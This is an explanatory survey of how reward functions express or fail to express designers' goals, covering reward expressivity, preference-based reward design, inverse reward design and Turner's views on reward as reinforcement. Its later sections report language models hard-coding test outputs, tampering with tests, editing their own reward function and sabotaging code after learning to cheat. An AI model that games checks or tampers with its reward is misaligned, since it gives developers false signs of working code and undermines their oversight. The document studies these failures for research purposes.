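For example, suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses one button per visit. The designer wants it to settle on red in one room and blue in the other, and doesn't mind which is which. No reward based only on the room and the button can make just those two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then red and blue are both best actions in each room, so pressing the same colour in both rooms is optimal too.

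The designer can express more tasks if acceptable policies only have to beat unacceptable ones, without being equal to one another. Suppose every policy is acceptable except pressing blue in both rooms. No reward makes the three acceptable policies exactly equal and the fourth worse, but a penalty of 1 for every press of blue ranks the fourth last. Even under this looser requirement, no reward can express the first task, because the values of the two mixed policies add up to the same total as those of the two uniform ones, so the mixed policies can't both beat both uniform ones.

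Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks with no suitable reward are therefore not rare, though most designers probably want something less strange than a random set of policies.

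A linear program finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single action. In the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, Abel and colleagues asked for two policies that are extremely cautious near the fire. A Q-learner quickly learned one of them from the reward the program designed. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learner settled on slightly different behaviour. Someone who wanted that much caution but wrote the usual reward would have stated the wrong goal.

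The objective reward in the foraging task, one point per worm, still expresses what the designers want. Abel and colleagues say they set aside a reward's effect on learning, so their results concern rewards that state a task. Those results don't show what a reader can infer from a reward chosen because it trains well.

Training on human feedback relies on the reward hypothesis in a messier setting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method assumes preferences, rewards and costs are equivalent. It mentions economists who doubt that anyone can measure preferences, since people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. It also describes a conflict between the hypothesis's general claim about reward and the practice of reducing many people's desires to one function.

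### Reward as a ranking of outcomes

W. Bradley Knox and his colleagues set a stricter standard, that the reward should rank whole trajectories, including bad ones, as people would. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) call a reward human-aligned if it follows a given preference ordering over trajectories. They distrust shaping because it introduces people's biases about how to do the task, and they think the reward should concern only the result.

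In their procedure, the designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For a driving task, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then picks measurable quantities, such as trip length in seconds, drops the redundant ones, and sets the weights by asking people to choose between imagined trajectories. Suppose the reward has one weight for minutes and one for hard braking. If someone accepts a trip that is five minutes longer to avoid two hard stops, a hard stop must count for more than 2.5 minutes. If they refuse five extra minutes to avoid one stop, it counts for less than 5. Each answer narrows the range, and a few questions narrow it enough to set the weight.

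Weights obtained this way do reflect what people want, and a reader may interpret them as the rates at which people would trade one thing for another. Read the same way, the foraging weights imply an absurd trade of 6.7 worms for one repeated action, so by this standard the foraging reward is badly misaligned. Yet the agent ate far more worms under it than under the aligned reward.

The corridor has a milder conflict under the designed reward that adds a penalty of 1 for every "left". Suppose two imperfect walks start from state 1. The first wastes its first move on "left" and leaves after 6 steps. The second turns back once from state 3 and leaves after 7. Their discounted returns are 0.59 and 0.53 under the objective reward, but −0.41 and −0.28 under the designed reward, which ranks the slower walk higher because its penalty comes later.

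Potential-based shaping does better on this test than Shi and Knox's remark suggests. Over a whole episode, a potential lowers the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking of fragments can change, because the potential of the last state doesn't cancel. Shi and Knox let designers add shaping terms if the selected quantities don't give the learner enough signal. That concession matters because most of the designed rewards in the earlier sections exist to strengthen the signal.

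Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, measure how well a designed reward aligns with the true one. They rank 500 trajectories from the same start by each reward and compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. Their tasks are setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. When they prompted a language model to write the reward, even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often led to no better alignment than no description. Their method, which fits weights to preferences between imagined trajectories, produced much better alignment. The preferences came from the true reward or from a language model, so the tests don't show how well the method would capture real people's wishes.

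Eureka and RDA, by contrast, judge a reward by the behaviour of the robot it trains. A reward can do well on that test and badly on the ranking test, as the foraging reward does. The ranking matters more if someone intends to reuse the reward for another learner.

People's comparisons of behaviour complicate the standard further. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of short trajectory segments in a grid world. Most methods for learning from such choices assume that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. A model in which people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behaviour, fitted the choices better.

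In the corridor, walking from state 3 to state 5 or to state 1 earns an objective reward of 0, so summed reward doesn't distinguish the two walks. The first walk has no regret, and the second has a regret of 0.81 − 0.81 × 0.656 = 0.28. If the objective reward is shaped with a potential equal to $V^*$, the second walk earns a total of −0.28, which is its regret with the sign reversed. So if people judge by regret and a developer fits a summed reward to their choices, the developer may recover the shaped reward, which already contains the solution to the corridor. That reward has the right best policy in this corridor, but it would mislead a learner in a corridor with its exit on the left. Some rewards learned from people may therefore be teaching signals that developers mistake for objectives.

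### Reward as evidence about the goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes that designers make mistakes. It treats the reward that the designer wrote as a proxy and has the agent infer the true reward from it. Unlike in the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the true reward only implicitly, and the agent doesn't know it at all.

The inference needs a model of how people choose proxies. The designer tries to find a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, so a proxy $\tilde r$ is more probable the better it works there:

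$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(\pi_{\tilde r}, r^*)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the behaviour the proxy produces in that environment, $U$ is its score under the true reward $r^*$, and $\beta$ is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. The agent can then avoid states whose true reward remains uncertain.

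Suppose a designer wrote the reward "1 for the exit" for a dry corridor, and the agent now works in a corridor with a puddle in state 3 and a slightly longer dry route around it. The designer would have written the same reward whether or not they minded puddles, because the first corridor had none. The reward is therefore no evidence about whether they mind puddles, even though, taken literally, it has no penalty for them. A cautious agent takes the dry route.

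This way of reading also works for rewards meant to teach, provided the reader knows the learner. Suppose the designer who added the bonus of 0.5 for going right from state 3 wants either a quick exit or as many crossings from state 3 to state 4 as possible. Before seeing the reward, the reader thinks the two goals equally likely. The designer had to choose between the objective reward with and without the bonus, and picks the one that works better for the goal nine times out of ten, or either if they work equally well.

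| The reader assumes the learner is | Effect of adding the bonus | Probability that the designer wants a quick exit |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner | It crosses for ever and never leaves | 10% |
| A planner of depth 2 | It leaves in 6 steps instead of 14, and crosses once either way | 64% |

The same reward supports opposite conclusions about what its designer wanted, depending on what the reader knows about the agent. A reader who knew that the foraging agent could not remember where it had looked would see that the plain reward makes it starve, and that a designer who wanted it to eat had a reason to choose such odd weights.

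*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer has approximately solved the optimal reward problem, in the version that Singh and colleagues posed in 2009. The method infers the intended objective from the reward the designer chose, so the inference goes wrong if designers solve that problem badly. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study abandoned a reward for one that scored far worse, and an agent that assumed a reliable designer would draw confident but wrong conclusions from that choice.

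A proxy is good evidence only about the environment it was written for. This can be expected even with a perfect designer, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, then combines the proxies into an estimate of the true reward, assuming that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has a program propose new environments to the designer, chosen so that the next proxy reveals as much as possible about the true reward. In the corridor example, such a program would propose an environment with a puddle before the agent met one.

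### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward does not encode a goal or express how good outcomes are, and that a trained agent will not come to value its reward signal above all else. He describes reward as a tool for changing the agent, writing that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

The policy-gradient learner in the corridor shows what he means. The reward only affects how much its preference scores change, and the finished policy holds no record of it. Suppose this learner now goes right almost every time, and the designer moves the reward from the right-hand exit to a new exit on the left. A planner that knows about the change turns round immediately. The policy-gradient learner keeps leaving by the right-hand exit, where every return is now 0, so its scores don't change.

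One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as a goal.

Another objection relies on proofs that reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. These proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Turner says no agent in the real world does that, because one that tried everything would soon kill itself.

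Turner limits his claim about what agents pursue to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, and he suspects that its scope depends on how much of an agent's computation is search at the time of acting. Sorg and colleagues' foraging agent does almost all of its computation as search, since it plans with its reward before every move. The recency-heavy reward is the agent's goal as plainly as a program can have one, though it was never the designers' goal. The case therefore supports Turner's claim about what a reward expresses but falls outside his claim about what agents pursue. Turner himself mentions reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the view that rewards represent what somebody ultimately prefers.

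### Language models that game their tests

In the standard example of reward hacking in language models, a developer rewards the model when its code passes a set of tests, and the model writes the expected outputs into the code instead of solving the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, as evidence of agents tampering with tests. The benchmark's tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring those instructions.

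In a later post, Turner separates two behaviours that share the name. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. He thinks almost all observed cases are specification gaming, which he says is frequent. Of the deployed models he had used, he found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, the worst for cutting corners.

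For evidence on reward optimisation, Turner relies on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic researchers led a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This result comes from one model and one training sequence, and models trained since then may differ. Turner also grants that there are no data on subtler forms of reward optimisation, in which a model picks an action because it will score well, without tampering with the scoring.

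Reading the model's reasoning does not settle the matter, because a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may

- use "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well
- repeat a pattern from texts about AI
- want reward as a means to something else
- want reward for its own sake.

Turner argued against only the last of these. Under the test he proposes, he would be proved wrong if a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to maximise reward, chose more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, to raise its reward signal by interfering with it rather than complete the task.

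He has also withdrawn one of his original arguments from 2022, that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. This does not hold for language models, which have read about rewards, and about AIs that chase them, before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, though still not the default result.

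Hard-coded answers are awkward for the view that the reward is the goal, since on that view the model did exactly what the developer asked. Knox's standard gives the clearest diagnosis: the tests give a fake program the same score as a real one, and people wouldn't. Inverse reward design would assume the tests were meant for a setting in which programmers write honest code, and so wouldn't take them as evidence that fake code is welcome. But this helps only if the model acts on its best guess about the developer's wishes, and ordinary training on test results doesn't produce such a model. Turner's account also fits, because the training strengthens whatever produced the passing code. The behaviour is equally consistent with a model that wants high scores, though, so it isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

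Changing the instructions during training gives sharper evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code when it worked as a programming agent. They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

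The rewards were the same in both runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model interprets its cheating. A model that cheats against the user's wishes also becomes more like a character who would do that, while a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions.

A simple learner shows how a prompt can change the lesson. Suppose a policy-gradient learner cheats with a probability that depends on one score, and that the score is the sum of a general tendency and a fixed boost whenever the prompt permits cheating. At first it cheats 10% of the time without permission and 90% with it. Training that rewards cheating continues until it cheats 99% of the time under the prompt in use. Without permission, the general tendency has to do all the work, and the learner ends up cheating 99% of the time on ordinary prompts. With permission, the tendency has to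 rise by only about a third as much, and the learner afterwards cheats 55% of the time on ordinary prompts. The prompt already accounts for most of the cheating, so the reward has less left to teach. (The real experiment measured how far the damage spread to other behaviour, which this learner can't show.)

The result supports Turner's view that a reward's effect on the learner is separate from what it expresses, because identical rewards produced different models. But the result is also compatible with the reward hypothesis. If the state includes the prompt, rewarding cheating agrees with the designer's stated wishes when the prompt permits it and contradicts them when it doesn't. On this reading, the new line made the stated task match the reward.

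Turner sketches the opposite trick, a way to build a reward optimiser on purpose. The developer would tell the model to complete tasks in order to maximise its numerical reward, collect its answers, and train on them, perhaps with that instruction removed. The reward would again be the same, but the model might learn to optimise for the number itself. He reports no test of the idea.

### A fixed proxy and a very capable agent

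Most reward hacking so far has done little harm, and designers usually patch the reward once they notice. Marklund and colleagues ask whether that will continue as agents become more capable. In their model, the designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. The agent knows its environment fully and picks the policy that scores highest on the proxy.

They compare the result with two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an untrained policy is useless but safe, like a robot that falls over and stays down. An agent that competently maximises a random reward rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and the outcome is worth about nothing to the designer. Catastrophe means falling below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

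$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\overline V+\overline\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the average and the spread of the true reward when an agent maximises the best possible uninformed reward. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins with these chances of heads, and grows as good outcomes become rarer. The number $p$ is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one outcome chosen in advance. If $p$ is small, the designer has to describe many good outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible in the actual environment.

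With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2=0.01$, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, and if it is one in a billion, 2.3 billion. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a large feedback project could collect the first amount but not the second. Marklund and colleagues estimate that an agent maintaining a company's software would need far more, millions or billions of terabytes, because they assume that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome. Picking out a safe outcome takes that much only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones. The force of the theorem therefore depends on how rare they are, which nobody has measured.

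The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second theorem lets similar outcomes within a cluster share a reward, but the rewards of different clusters remain independent. People's values are surely more regular than this. Marklund and colleagues argue that clustering would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

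A third theorem shows that, however little information about the true reward a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy within that limit leads to a better policy than the untrained one if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. This assumes that some policies that look equally good beforehand are actually better than others. The corridor is a small example, since the 0.5 bonus helps the shallow planners and traps the deeper ones.

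The theorem means that a fixed proxy that is harmless for today's agent may be a poor statement of intent for a more capable one. Inferring the true reward doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because an agent that scores each outcome by its best guess of the true reward, or by the worst plausible value, is still maximising a fixed proxy. Caution helps only if the agent can fall back on something it knows to be safe, such as doing nothing, when every outcome it could reach is uncertain.

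Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial training methods produce. But the agent in the theorem maximises its reward by definition, and Turner disputes that trained models do. Companies usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and such a system is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work. For agents that do maximise a reward, they suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, which would make it somewhat less useful, or letting it keep learning what people want while it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.
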